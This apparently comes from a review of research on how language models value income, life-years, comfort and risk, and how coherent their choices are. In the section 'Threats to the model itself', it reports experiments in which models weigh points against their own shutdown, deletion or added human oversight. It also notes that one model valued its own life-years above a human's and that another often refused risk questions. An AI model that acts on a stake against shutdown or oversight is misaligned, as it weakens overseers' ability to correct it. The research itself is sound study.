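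Reasoning made GPT-5.4 willing to give up more income for an extra year of life, but less willing to put up with a hard job for it. The weight on longevity divided by the weight on hardship at work was 2.1 times the human figure for direct answers and 1.3 times after reasoning. Hardship at work is the closest thing in the experiment to a reliable comparison with quality of life. The experiment also varied a sentence about good health before the final illness, but people responded to it too weakly to give a useful human benchmark.

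The gap between the model's direct and reasoned answers violates procedure invariance, and so is a failure of coherence, if both settings are valid ways of asking. One could argue that the reasoned answer should replace the direct one, as a person's considered answer might replace a hasty one. The model's real rate would then be 2.27, although its direct answers are closer to people's valuations. The two prompts also differed slightly. For direct answers, the researchers began the model's reply with "I prefer the life of the person in Option", so it only had to supply the letter. They did not do this when the model reasoned, which may explain some of the gap. In either case, someone who switches on reasoning may change the trade-off without realising it.

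Abdel Haq and colleagues suggest that reasoning draws attention to the most striking features of a story, which helps to predict choices, while weighing income against longevity may depend more on intuition. This fits their estimates of the income value of everything in each story that they did not randomly change, such as family, friendships and career. When the model answered directly, its values rose one for one with people's, with an R² of 0.84, which fell to 0.58 when the model reasoned first.

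The rate also differs between models. In the same test on six earlier or smaller OpenAI models, the rate relative to people's was 0.28 for GPT-4o mini, 0.49 for GPT-4.1 mini, 0.69 for GPT-4.1, 0.95 for GPT-4o, 1.21 for o4-mini and 1.42 for o3. Replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-5.4 in reasoning mode would multiply the value of a year of life, in terms of income, by eight. The experiment did not cover other companies' models, such as Claude and Gemini, or any open model.

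A single rate for each model is an average over many stories. In a preliminary check on three pairs of stories, the researchers held one life fixed and varied the income and age at death in the other. They asked GPT-4o to choose between the two lives 50 times for each of 100 combinations of income and age. The model generally became more likely to choose the varied life as its income and length increased. The boundary between choosing and rejecting that life was clear for one pair but quite blurred for another.

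The last row of the table shows the effect of story order, which should not matter at all. People's choices depended slightly on which story they saw first. When GPT-5.4 answered directly, the effect was five times as large as in people and in the opposite direction. When it reasoned first, the effect was 1.7 times as large as in people and in the same direction. Because the order was random and the analysis allowed for it, this effect does not bias the exchange rates, but it could still determine a single choice between two lives that the model values almost equally.

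### Could the model simply be imitating text?

Some critics call language models "stochastic parrots", meaning that they reproduce patterns in text without representing what the text is about. On this view, GPT-5.4 picks whichever story sounds more like a description of a good life, and the weights in the table do not reflect any real trade-off. Abdel Haq and colleagues reply, in part, that the human results were unpublished when they questioned the model, so it could not have copied them.

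A seminar abstract by Luttmer (2024), *Living Large or Long*, outlined the method. The study's entry in a public trial registry, Chandra (2025), *Living Large or Long*, gave the ranges for income and age at death but no results. The design was therefore public a year before the March 2026 version of GPT-5.4 that the researchers used, but the model could not have learned the estimates from the registry.

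This answers only part of the objection. Chandra notes that economists usually estimate the value of longer life from the extra pay people receive for dangerous work. Such estimates have been in print for decades and could have shaped the model's answers. Abdel Haq and colleagues think the model picks up preferences from novels, obituaries and online discussions, so they and the critics largely agree on where its answers come from. They disagree about whether those answers reflect specific amounts or only a general sense of what sounds good.

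A model with only that general sense would favour longer and richer lives, but the rate at which it traded one for the other could be far from people's. GPT-4o mini fits this description fairly well, since its rate is about a quarter of the human one. GPT-5.4's direct answers are harder to explain this way, because they changed with randomly chosen numbers within the same story and produced a rate that may match the human one. The evidence is moderate, because the interval around that rate is wide and the model's answers were further from people's when it reasoned first.

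Whether a model is imitating matters less for coherence than it first appears. A model that always traded income for years of life at the same rate would be coherent even if it were an imitator, and a rate that depends on the reasoning setting is a problem for coherence regardless of where the model learned it.

### Prices for waiting, hunger and pain

The rate at which models trade income for longevity may not be typical of how they trade money for other things. In *Cash or Comfort*, Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues (2025) told six models that they were assistants making decisions for a user and asked them to accept or decline offers of money in return for discomfort. None of the offers involved a shorter life, and the closest to a health question was an electric shock, described as painful but not dangerous, at half the highest level the user could tolerate.

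The researchers made each offer five times, at 100 amounts from €0.10 to €1,000, and calculated the payment at which the model would accept half the time:

| | One hour's wait | Walking 5 km | One hour's wait for food | Electric shock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | €0.20 | €2.57 | €2.15 | €1.86 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | €0.96 | €1.64 | €4.19 | €1.07 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | €1.82 | €4.03 | €5.93 | €1.33 |
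| GPT-4o | €5.32 | €22.25 | €23.18 | €148.74 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | €7.95 | €2.84 | under €0.10 | over €1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | €11.09 | €8.57 | €52.47 | €4.77 |

GPT-4o priced the shock at 28 times as much as an hour's wait, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet priced it at less than half as much. If the models differed only in how highly they value money, these ratios would be the same. A user who asked both models whether to accept some pain to avoid a delay could get opposite advice.

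Each set of prices, however odd, could still be coherent by itself, but other results are harder to defend. Every model tended, in at least one scenario, to reject or undervalue money that came with no discomfort, and some turned down €1,000 for waiting zero minutes. When asked why, models often replied that the offer was suspicious. The prompt mentioned no catch, though suspicion would be sensible in real life, where free money usually has one. Some models also declined offers of exactly €10, €100 or €1,000 while accepting slightly smaller ones, which no fixed value for an hour of waiting can explain.

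Asking the models to reason before answering made both problems less common. It also lowered the price of an hour's wait in all six models, with the drop ranging from slight for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to €7.95 down to €0.55 for Mixtral. After reasoning, the models therefore gave money more weight relative to waiting, whereas GPT-5.4 gave it less weight relative to years of life. The prices also changed with wording and language. When the user described the situation in the first person, GPT-4o's price fell from €5.32 to €2.49, while DeepSeek-V3's rose from €1.82 to €4.41. In English, Llama accepted an hour's wait for the user in exchange for about €1, but in Chinese it rejected the wait for every amount up to €1,000.

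Newer models have since replaced all six. The results concern everyday inconvenience, so they are indirect evidence about life and health. They also do not hold for all everyday trade-offs. *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (2026) cites an earlier study that found strong alignment between models and people on the value of travel time.

Published exchange rates may also make models look more coherent than they are, because researchers can report a rate only when a model's choices yield a sensible one. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) estimated what models would pay for features of a hotel room. They obtained usable figures for Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but left out four smaller models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, after finding that such models often picked the first option whatever it was,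 or seemed to prefer higher prices.

### Life-years in preventive care

In *Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models*, Avnat, Yanko and colleagues (2026) studied how models choose among measures that might lengthen a patient's life when a doctor has only five minutes to discuss them. They gave seven models a survey that 137 American primary-care physicians had answered in 2017. The models were GPT-5-mini, GPT-4.1-mini, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3.

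The survey described two patients, both obese smokers with high blood pressure, and listed 12 or 13 services for each, such as cancer screening, help with quitting smoking and advice on diet. Respondents rated from 1 to 5 how likely they would be to discuss each service in a 40-minute visit and in a short visit with five minutes left for prevention. Their answers could be scored against estimates of the years of life each service would add for each patient. Breast cancer screening, for example, adds about 1.5 months for the average woman, and more for a woman with a family history of the disease.

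The models ranked the services much as the physicians had, with an average correlation of 0.83. The average was 0.90 for models with reasoning and 0.79 for those without. The models undervalued advice on diet, exercise or weight even more than the physicians did. Avnat and colleagues describe such advice as highly effective but neglected. In the short visits, 38% of physicians gave it a high priority, compared with only 8.8% of the models' answers.

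Several models nevertheless scored better than the physicians on years of life gained per service chosen. One did so in the long visit with the first patient, and four did so in each of the other three scenarios. This measure rewards short lists, as an example from the researchers' own prompts makes clear. Suppose five services would add 0.80, 0.30, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.10 years:

Top two services: 1.10 years in total, or 0.55 per service

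Top four services: 1.60 years in total, or 0.40 per service

The shorter list scores higher, but if the doctor has time for all four services, the patient gains half a year less from it than from the longer list. In every scenario, respondents who chose fewer services tended to score higher. None of the models reached the best possible score for the number of services they chose, and neither did the physicians.

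These ratings do not establish an exchange rate. A model may give exercise a low priority because it underestimates how many years exercise adds, because it predicts that a five-minute conversation is unlikely to change the patient's habits, or because it gives less weight to years gained through exercise than to years gained through screening. Only the last reason would be a trade-off between years of life and something else. The prompt also had each model answer as a physician of a given age and background in May 2017, so its answers are partly predictions of what doctors would do.

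Avnat and colleagues also asked the models to improve on the physicians' ratings, and explicitly told them to weigh the number of years gained per service against the total. Only 11% of the combinations of model, prompt and scenario produced a significant gain in years per service. Most of the consistent gains came in the long visits. In the short ones, where choosing well matters most, the typical revision left the score unchanged or made it worse.

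## Transitivity and consistent preference for more of a good

An exchange rate describes a chooser's values only if the choices behind it are consistent with one another. Several experiments have tested whether language models choose consistently, mostly with outcomes unrelated to health, and their results conflict. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Utility Engineering* that large models have coherent preferences, and that coherence increases with capability. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) made some of the outcomes from that study slightly better or worse and found that even the most capable models often made contradictory choices.

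### The evidence for coherence

Mazeika and colleagues gave 23 models forced choices between outcomes from a set of about 500, which ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok 2 and 18 open models from families such as Llama and Qwen. Newer models have since replaced all of them.

Five hundred outcomes make almost 125,000 pairs, so the researchers asked about only some of them. A program started with a random selection of pairs and fitted utilities to the answers. It then added pairs whose outcomes had similar utilities, or that included outcomes it had rarely compared, and refitted the utilities.

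To test transitivity, the researchers drew groups of three outcomes at random and calculated how likely a model's answers were to be circular. Answers chosen by coin toss would be circular a quarter of the time. The probability was below 1% for the largest models and tended to be higher for models with lower scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The fitted utilities were also more accurate for larger models at predicting choices left out of the fit.

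Similar tests on newer models give similar results. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the fit on seven models, including GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, with outcomes about religion, animals, countries and policy. The utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) scored transitivity in economic choices, where 1 means no cycles. OpenAI's frontier models and Llama 3.1 70B scored 1, and Qwen 3 8B had the lowest score, 0.957. Neither study included choices about length or quality of life.

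### Exchange rates between lives, and between dates

The best-known results of *Utility Engineering* are its exchange rates between human lives. The researchers asked models to compare different numbers of people from different groups, such as ten Americans or one Japanese person being saved from a terminal illness. After fitting a utility to every outcome, they drew a curve for each group *X*:

*U*(*N* people from *X*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*

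Here *a* measures how quickly utility rises with the number of people, and *b* is the utility of saving one person. To find how many Americans are worth one Japanese person, set the two utilities equal. Since ln 1 = 0, this gives

*N* = e^((*b* for Japan − *b* for the US) / *a* for the US)

If the two values of *b* differ by 1.15 and *a* is 0.5, *N* is e^2.3, or about 10. These values of *a* and *b* are only an illustration, but the result is roughly the rate Mazeika and colleagues report for GPT-4o. They also report that GPT-4o would trade about ten Christian lives for one atheist life, and that it valued quality-adjusted life years for itself above the same number for a middle-class American. They left out any group whose utilities did not fit the curve well.

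These results concern life and health, but the comparisons are between the people who benefit. They do not show how a model would trade a longer life against a healthier one for the same person.

Because the formula is exponential, small changes in the utility gap produce large changes in the rates. If the gap in the example shrinks from 1.15 to 0.2, the rate falls from 10 to about 1.5. The fitted utilities span about six units, so a change of less than one unit is enough to remove most of a bias that looks shocking.

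The researchers also measured an exchange rate between money now and money later. They offered each model a choice between $1,000 now and a sum from $500 to $30,000 after a delay of 1 to 60 months. They used the choices to estimate what delayed sum the model valued as much as $1,000 now. A hyperbolic curve fitted GPT-4o's answers closely, while an exponential curve fitted them poorly.

With exponential discounting, each month of delay reduces a sum's value by the same percentage. With hyperbolic discounting, the value of a sum after *n* months is multiplied by 1/(1 + *kn*), so each further month reduces it by a smaller percentage. Suppose *k* is 0.1 and the choice is between $1,000 now and $1,500 in six months. The $1,500 is worth 1,500/1.6, or $938, so the chooser takes the $1,000. If both payments are two years further away, the $1,000 is worth $294 and the $1,500 is worth $375, so the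 chooser prefers to wait for the $1,500. If the same curve applies at every date, the chooser will switch to the $1,000 as the payments get closer.

People often discount hyperbolically too. Mazeika and colleagues emphasise that hyperbolic curves give considerable weight to the distant future, and they found that these curves fitted more capable models better. However, they excluded models whose answers gave no consistent curve, and a model that discounts money hyperbolically may treat years of life differently.

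### Objections about order and wording

When neither outcome was clearly preferred, GPT-4o tended to answer "A" regardless of the order of the outcomes, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". This suggests that some choices reflect a preference for a letter rather than an outcome. Mazeika and colleagues reply that a model forced to choose expresses indifference by always giving the same letter. For example, GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when choosing between a car and $3,000, but consistently chose the money when the sum was $10,000 and the car when it was $1,000. Across many models, counting such same-letter answers as 50–50 also made the fitted utilities better at predicting other choices.

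The reply works well far from the point of indifference, but less well near it. Suppose GPT-4o also answered "A" in both orders at $4,000. It would then count as indifferent between the car and either sum, though it would presumably prefer $4,000 to $3,000. If a model is indifferent across a wide range, we can't infer a precise exchange rate from its choices.

Critics also objected that the prompt asks which state of the world the model would prefer, so a model might compare two pieces of news without assuming that saving one group means losing the other. One critic reran the GPT-4o experiment with each option stating who would live and who would die. The rate of Christian to atheist lives fell from about 6 to about 1.4, and the rate of American to Japanese lives from about 6 to about 1.7.

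Mazeika and colleagues had tested other changes to the prompt, including translating it into six other languages, relabeling the options, rephrasing the questions and adding long passages of unrelated programming work. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini stayed highly correlated across these changes. But a correlation over hundreds of outcomes mostly reflects large differences in utility, so it can stay high even when the small differences that determine an exchange rate change a lot.

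*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn et al., 2026) found this pattern in five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B. The models faced the same choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad ordering of 50 outcomes stayed the same, but exchange rates, such as how many lives in one region equal one in another, changed by a median factor of 2.47. The evidence for a stable ranking of very different outcomes is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular rate.

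### The ladder test

Ajayi and colleagues tested monotonicity by improving one option step by step while the alternative stayed the same.

From the 510 outcomes in *Utility Engineering*, the researchers selected those with a property that could get better or worse by degrees. They excluded outcomes that differ only in quantity, such as receiving $50 or $100. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three worse and three better versions of each selected outcome to make a seven-tier ladder with the original in the middle. Because of the exclusion, a ladder could describe milder and milder pain, but not one, two or three extra years of life. Human reviewers flagged 35 ladders for revision.

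GPT-5.5 then audited 146 ladders in three ways:

- It compared every two tiers of a ladder in both orders, and had to agree with the intended ranking at least 95% of the time.
- It judged ten times whether each step up the ladder changed only the intended property.
- It sorted the seven statements from a shuffled list, and had to recover the intended order exactly.

One hundred ladders survived all three checks. The check on the steps was lenient because the researchers did not use it to exclude the 115 ladders they treated as inconclusive. Only 9 ladders passed it outright, and 22 failed.

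In the main experiment, each tier faced the same 30 comparison statements from other categories. The model chose between a tier and a comparison statement 20 times, ten in each order, and the share of trials in which it picked the tier is the tier's win rate. One ladder and one comparison statement therefore give a curve of seven win rates, and each model produces 3,000 curves. A curve passes if the win rate never falls from one tier to the next. Ajayi and colleagues give this example:

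Passes: 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65, 0.75, 0.90

Fails: 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.48, 0.75, 0.90

The monotonicity score is the percentage of curves that pass. The researchers also tested statistically whether each curve trended upward overall, even if it dipped somewhere. The table gives both results, with reasoning off and on.

| | Monotonicity score, off | Monotonicity score, on | Curves with an upward trend, off | Curves with an upward trend, on |
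|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Standard | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| Mistral Small | – | 59.8% | – | 84.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.0% | – | 81.5% | – |
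| Ministral 3B | 58.2% | – | 83.6% | – |
| GLM-4.5 Base | 10.1% | – | 87.4% | – |

The average monotonicity score was 59.5%. When the models compared two tiers of the same ladder directly, they picked the one the researchers ranked higher 97.3% of the time on average. The contradictions appeared when the models compared each tier with something else.

Reasoning raised the scores of all three GPT-5.4 versions by 17 to 33 percentage points. It raised the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and Nemotron 3 Super slightly and lowered the score of GLM-4.5 Hybrid by almost nine points. The large gains may therefore be specific to OpenAI's models.

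Larger models did not consistently score higher, contrary to what *Utility Engineering* would predict. GPT-5.4 Mini scored higher than GPT-5.4 Standard in both settings, and the small Llama 3.1 8B scored slightly higher than GPT-5.4 Standard with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, may make the small model more coherent, but three sizes from a single family are not enough to establish this.

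The more lenient measures show that models respond to improvements. On average, 77.2% of curves had a significant upward trend. The closest curve without reversals explained 93% of the variation in win rates, although steadily falling curves also score well on this measure. In 95.1% of the combinations of ladder and model, the tier predicted choices left out of the analysis significantly better than randomly shuffled tiers did.

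The monotonicity score can also be too lenient, because a flat curve passes. A model that preferred the comparison statement to every tier would score 100%. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning has the highest score in the table but the lowest share of upward trends. At least 22% of its curves must have passed without a significant rise. Flat curves are reasonable when the comparison statement is far better or far worse than the whole ladder, but they give little evidence of whether the model can make fine distinctions.

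Scores were highest for ladders about life and species, averaging 68% without reasoning and 89% with it. Scores for personal freedom were 38% and 39%. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce disagreements in their training data, which are greater for subjects like freedom and religion than for the protection of life. The results offer only limited encouragement about medical questions, because the life and species category contains only four ladders and none of the ladders compares length of life with quality of life.

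### When a broken ladder is a cycle

Suppose a model prefers tier 5 of a ladder to tier 4 when it sees them together. It also prefers tier 4 to some comparison statement C, but prefers C to tier 5. The three choices form a cycle:

tier 5 over tier 4, tier 4 over C, C over tier 5

No ranking can contain all three, so a model's preferences can look transitive on a fixed set of outcomes but prove intransitive when the set also includes improved versions of those outcomes.

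A fall in the win rate produces such a cycle only if it crosses 50%. If tier 4 beats C in 90% of trials and tier 5 beats C in 70%, the language model usually prefers both tiers to C, so there is no cycle. The fall violates strong stochastic transitivity, but a statistical model in which each outcome has its own amount of noise could still explain it. The monotonicity score counts all falls equally, so a score of 59.5% does not mean that 40.5% of the curves contain a cycle.

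### How much of the failure could be noise

The fall from 0.50 to 0.48 in the example is smaller than the 0.05 change that one answer out of 20 would make. Even a perfectly coherent chooser would often fail because of such small differences. If the true win rates were those of the passing curve above and the 20 trials were independent, the measured win rate would dip at least once by chance more than half the time.

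Even occasional dips can also lower the strict test's score considerably, because each curve has six steps and a single dip fails it. If dips occurred independently, a score of 59.5% would correspond to a dip at about one step in 12. The rate would be about one step in seven for GPT-5.4 Standard without reasoning and one in 27 for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning.

But random variation between trials probably explains less than this suggests. Ajayi and colleagues set the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its replies, to zero. A model then usually gives the same answer to a repeated prompt, so the 20 trials are closer to two separate answers, one for each order. The researchers also report that most win rates were near 0 or 1, which makes a dip more likely to be a real reversal.

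Repetition does not remove noise caused by wording. If one tier contains an awkward phrase, the model may undervalue that tier every time, against many of the 30 comparison statements. To rule this out, researchers would need to test several wordings of each tier. Ajayi and colleagues define a resampling measure that would estimate how many failures are compatible with chance, but do not report its results.

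The lowest score in the table, for GLM-4.5 Base, may be partly due to how it was measured. The researchers read the probability of each answer directly from this model, which had no training as an assistant. Exact probabilities are almost never equal, so a curve can fail because of tiny dips that would not show up in a count of 20 answers.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested more directly whether noise could explain models' contradictions. Seven open models, including GPT-OSS 20B, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 35B, compared jokes, city populations, the half-lives of isotopes, and people in the path of a runaway car. In the last task, which concerns life and death but not health, they had to choose whom to sacrifice. The models violated strong stochastic transitivity more often than they would if their choices came from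 a single noisy ranking, even when the wording and the order of the options were fixed.

Their test assumes that all items are equally noisy, but the utility model in *Utility Engineering* does not. Some of the contradictions are too strong to fit either model. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. Violations also appeared in questions about city populations, which have right and wrong answers, so they are not limited to questions of value.

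Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model contains several coherent rankings, and that each reply follows one of them. The combined answers can then form a cycle, as majority votes can among patients with different rankings. In the sacrifice task, they estimated that DeepSeek-R1 14B used the equivalent of almost five rankings, while one was enough for Gemma 4 31B. If they are right, two patients who ask the same model the same question could get answers based on different values.

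### Threats to the model itself

*Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) also varied the strength of one consideration step by step, but its trade-offs concern the model's own situation, not human health. Models were instructed to maximise their points in a game where they picked 1, 2 or 3 and received that many points. Picking 3 also brought a penalty for the model, such as less computing power, restricted capabilities, more human oversight, shutdown or deletion. The prompt rated the penalty from 0 to 10. In a sixth version, picking 2 earned the model free time.

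The researchers tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and asked each question 50 times at every strength. In 23 of the 48 combinations of model and version, the strength of the cost or reward had a significant effect on the model's choices. In 15 of the 48, the scale included a switching point, where the model would take the three points half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, switched when the rating for deletion reached 4.5.

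Only five combinations met the standard for meaningful coherence, which required a substantial change that was either smooth or a clean switch. Another 17 showed a weaker response, and 26 showed no trade-off.

A model with no trade-off need not be incoherent. Because the model was instructed to maximise points, always taking three points is a consistent policy, whatever the penalty. GPT-4o's choices changed almost completely as the threat of deletion grew, but they fell into the weaker group because the change was irregular. Irregular patterns are better evidence of incoherence, and Mikaelson and colleagues found them in 45.8% of combinations. Some of these may be small dips due to chance, as in the ladder test.

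### Why the tests disagree

A very crude chooser could pass the tests in *Utility Engineering*. For example, it might sort outcomes into ten equally large classes, from terrible to wonderful, always prefer the higher class, and pick at random between outcomes in the same class. Three random outcomes fall into the same class about 1% of the time, and random picks produce a cycle in a quarter of those cases. The overall rate of cycles is therefore about 0.25%, well below the 1% that *Utility Engineering* reports for the largest models. Fitted utilities would predict about 95% of this chooser's answers to random pairs, roughly the accuracy reported in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*.

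The same chooser would do badly on a ladder whose tiers all belonged to the same class as the comparison statement, because its win rates would vary randomly from tier to tier. Low cycle rates and high accuracy are therefore good evidence that a model can tell terrible outcomes from good ones, but weak evidence that it can weigh two similar outcomes consistently.

Other tests that demand precision also find problems. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) asks models for the exact change in price that would make two offers equally good to a user, and finds that their judgments are inconsistent. Results also depend on how much error a test allows. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) requires a model to follow one fixed ranking on every pair, at least half the time under a lenient standard and at least 90% of the time under a strict one. A model that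 follows its ranking 70% of the time on every pair would pass only the lenient standard.

Newer models might do better on the strict tests. The ladder test used models available by spring 2026, and no published repeat appears to cover models released since that summer.

Unlike the imaginary chooser, real models nearly always identify the better of two adjacent tiers in a direct comparison. They seem less precise when they compare each tier with something of a different kind. Trade-offs between length and quality of life require such comparisons, and the options are often close. In the opening example, the patient considering an operation had to choose between 7.2 and 7.98 QALYs. A model could reliably tell mild pain from severe pain, and eight years from twelve, and still give inconsistent advice about how many years a reduction in pain is worth.

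## Choices under risk and over time

The QALY calculation for the patient considering surgery assumed that she was risk-neutral. Many people are not, and a model that advises them may have its own attitude to risk.

Suppose a patient can choose between ten more years of life for certain and a treatment with an even chance of five years or sixteen. The treatment offers 10.5 years on average, so a patient who cares only about the expected number of years would take it. A patient who turns it down is risk-averse over length of life.

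### Two reasons to refuse the gamble

One reason is that later years may add less utility than earlier ones, so the curve of utility against years flattens. If the utility of *T* years is the square root of *T*, the certain option is slightly better:

Ten years for certain: √10 = 3.16

Even chance of five or sixteen: (√5 + √16) / 2 = 3.12

The other reason is a distorted sense of probability. Suppose every year counts equally, but the patient treats a 50% chance of the better outcome as if it were 42%. The treatment is worth 5 + 0.42 × 11 = 9.6 years to her, so she again prefers ten years.

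A gamble with a small chance of a long life can help show whether a patient's utility flattens as years are added or she plays down middling chances. She could be offered a choice between 6.5 years for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of 16 years and a 90% chance of 5. The gamble averages only 6.1 years, so anyone whose utility flattens and who takes the chances at face value will refuse it. But people who play down middling chances often exaggerate small ones. If the patient treats 10% as 19% and values each year equally, the gamble is worth 5 + 0.19 × 11 = 7.1 years to her, and she accepts.

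Someone who plays down every chance of a better outcome, as in Buchak's rule with squared probabilities, would refuse both gambles. To tell this person from the patient with flattening utility, a researcher can add 20 years to every outcome of the first question, so that the choice is between 30 years for certain and an even chance of 25 or 36. The square-root curve is straighter at these lengths, and (√25 + √36) / 2 = 5.5 is just above √30 ≈ 5.48, so the patient with flattening utility now takes the gamble. The person who squares probabilities values the gamble at only 25 + 0.25 × 11 = 27.75 years and still refuses. This second test doesn't work for every utility curve, since some bend just as much at 30 years as at 10.

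The difference matters to an adviser because a patient who places less value on later years is expressing a preference, while one who has misjudged a 50% chance might change her mind if it were explained better.

### Testing the axioms on reasoning models

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak and colleagues tested whether models satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, with and without reasoning. They used open models, including Qwen3 4B and 8B, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 7B, and let them answer "A", "B" or "Indifferent".

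- Completeness: the model saw the same pair twice with the order swapped. It failed if it declined to compare the options or if its answer depended on the order.
- Transitivity: the model compared all three pairs from a set of three options. In one set, it could tell a lie that saves a life, tell the truth and let a person die, or stay silent and let a person die.
- Continuity: the model chose between $20 for certain and a gamble on $30 or $10, as the chance of $30 rose from 0 to 100% in steps of five points. It had to switch to the gamble once and not switch back.
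- Independence: the model chose between two options before and after the researchers mixed the same third outcome into both. One question offered a 67% chance of $30 or a 67% chance of $20, with $10 otherwise in both cases.

Tak and colleagues report that models of every family and size violated the axioms less often with reasoning on, and that models without reasoning often failed basic requirements. They show the violation rates only in charts, without giving the numbers.

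The tests of continuity and independence are easier than they sound. Their prompts told the model to maximise its monetary gain, so it could answer by arithmetic alone, without revealing its own preferences. In the independence question above, one option is also plainly better than the other. Failing is therefore a gross error, but a model that passes might still switch between the bold and the cautious treatment, as Oliver's participants did.

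The researchers also measured risk attitudes without telling the model what to maximise. They offered a choice between a certain sum of $10 to $100 and a gamble with an expected value up to 15% higher or lower. With reasoning on, Qwen3 4B switched sharply between the two options where their expected values were equal. Its fitted utility curve was almost straight and its fitted probability weighting almost undistorted, so it showed neither of the two reasons for refusing the gamble over years of life. With reasoning off, models often hardly responded to the difference in expected value.

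The chances in these gambles ran from 30% to 70%, so the results don't show how the model treats a 5% risk of death. The model was also no longer neutral when the chances were unknown. Given a choice between an urn with equal numbers of winning and losing balls and one with an unknown mix, most of the models almost always picked the known urn. If that carried over to medicine, they would favour an established treatment over a new one with an uncertain success rate, even when nothing suggested the new one was worse.

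One published example concerns lives, though not years of life. Qwen3 4B was asked whether it was morally better to save one life for certain or to take an action with a 25% chance of saving five and a 75% chance of saving three. The second option always saves at least three people. When told to act like a frightened human, the model calculated that the second option would save 3.5 lives on average, but still chose to save one. That violates stochastic dominance, the principle that even rival theories of risk share. The instruction to be frightened may explain the answer, but patients who ask about serious illness are often frightened too. Tak and colleagues found that similar prompts almost entirely stopped models from gambling.

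### Newer models follow the expected value

Larger and more recent models show the same tendency towards risk neutrality. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) had models choose between a sure payment of 5 to 15 tokens and an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing. They then estimated the sure payment that each model valued as much as the gamble. This estimate would be about 9.5 for a risk-neutral chooser who takes the gamble over nine tokens but not over ten. It was 7.57 for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6.

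For GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6, rewording the question or changing the answer format moved this figure by less than 0.2 tokens. Claude Opus 5 was more cautious, and its figure was less stable, moving by almost 1.5 tokens depending on whether the sure payments appeared all at once or separately. Claude Opus 5.5 was more cautious still and often refused to answer.

Mikaelson and colleagues think the newer models are steadier because they calculate the expected value and follow it. They also found many of these models surprisingly insensitive to whether the stakes were money or computer chips, and to legal or moral constraints. Such a model satisfies the axioms of coherent choice. But if it treated years of life the same way, it would recommend the even chance of five or sixteen years over ten certain years to every patient, including those for whom the ten certain years are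 better.

Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment cannot show whether a cautious model dislikes risk or values each additional token less than the last. Because every gamble had even odds, the experiment also cannot distinguish a flattening utility curve from a distorted sense of probability.

### Whether a risk attitude carries over between tasks

A model's choices between money gambles would be a useful guide to its medical advice if models that are cautious with money were also cautious in other matters. Fish, Sosa and Murthy (2026), in *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs*, tested whether they are, using 54 models from six companies, released between January 2025 and July 2026.

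They first excluded models whose answers would be hard to interpret, which left only 29. A model had to answer at least 95% of the risk questions correctly in *STEER*, an earlier benchmark of economic rationality (Raman, Amouyal and colleagues, 2024). It also had to be reliable, meaning that its answers to repeated survey questions did not vary too much, its choices between gambles came close to a single switching point, and its repeated advice on the same problem was similarly risky at least 40% of the time.

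These models then answered surveys about how likely they would be to do things such as take a skydiving class, chose between sure payments and gambles with prizes from $10 to $1 billion, and gave advice on real people's dilemmas. The dilemmas included 508 that participants had written about their own lives, such as whether to start a new career. Another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, judged which reply in each pair was riskier.

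Survey answers predicted how risky a model's advice was, but choices between money gambles did not. The table shows five of the 29 models. The money column shows how far below a gamble's expected value a sure payment could fall and still be as good to the model as the gamble, averaged over the gambles with large prizes. An advice score above zero means the model gave riskier advice than the average model.

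| | Survey score (1 to 7) | Caution with money | Riskiness of advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3.34 | 13% | 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.08 | 43% | 0.25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.93 | 51% | 0.43 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2.37 | 6% | −0.68 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.27 | 42% | 0.04 |

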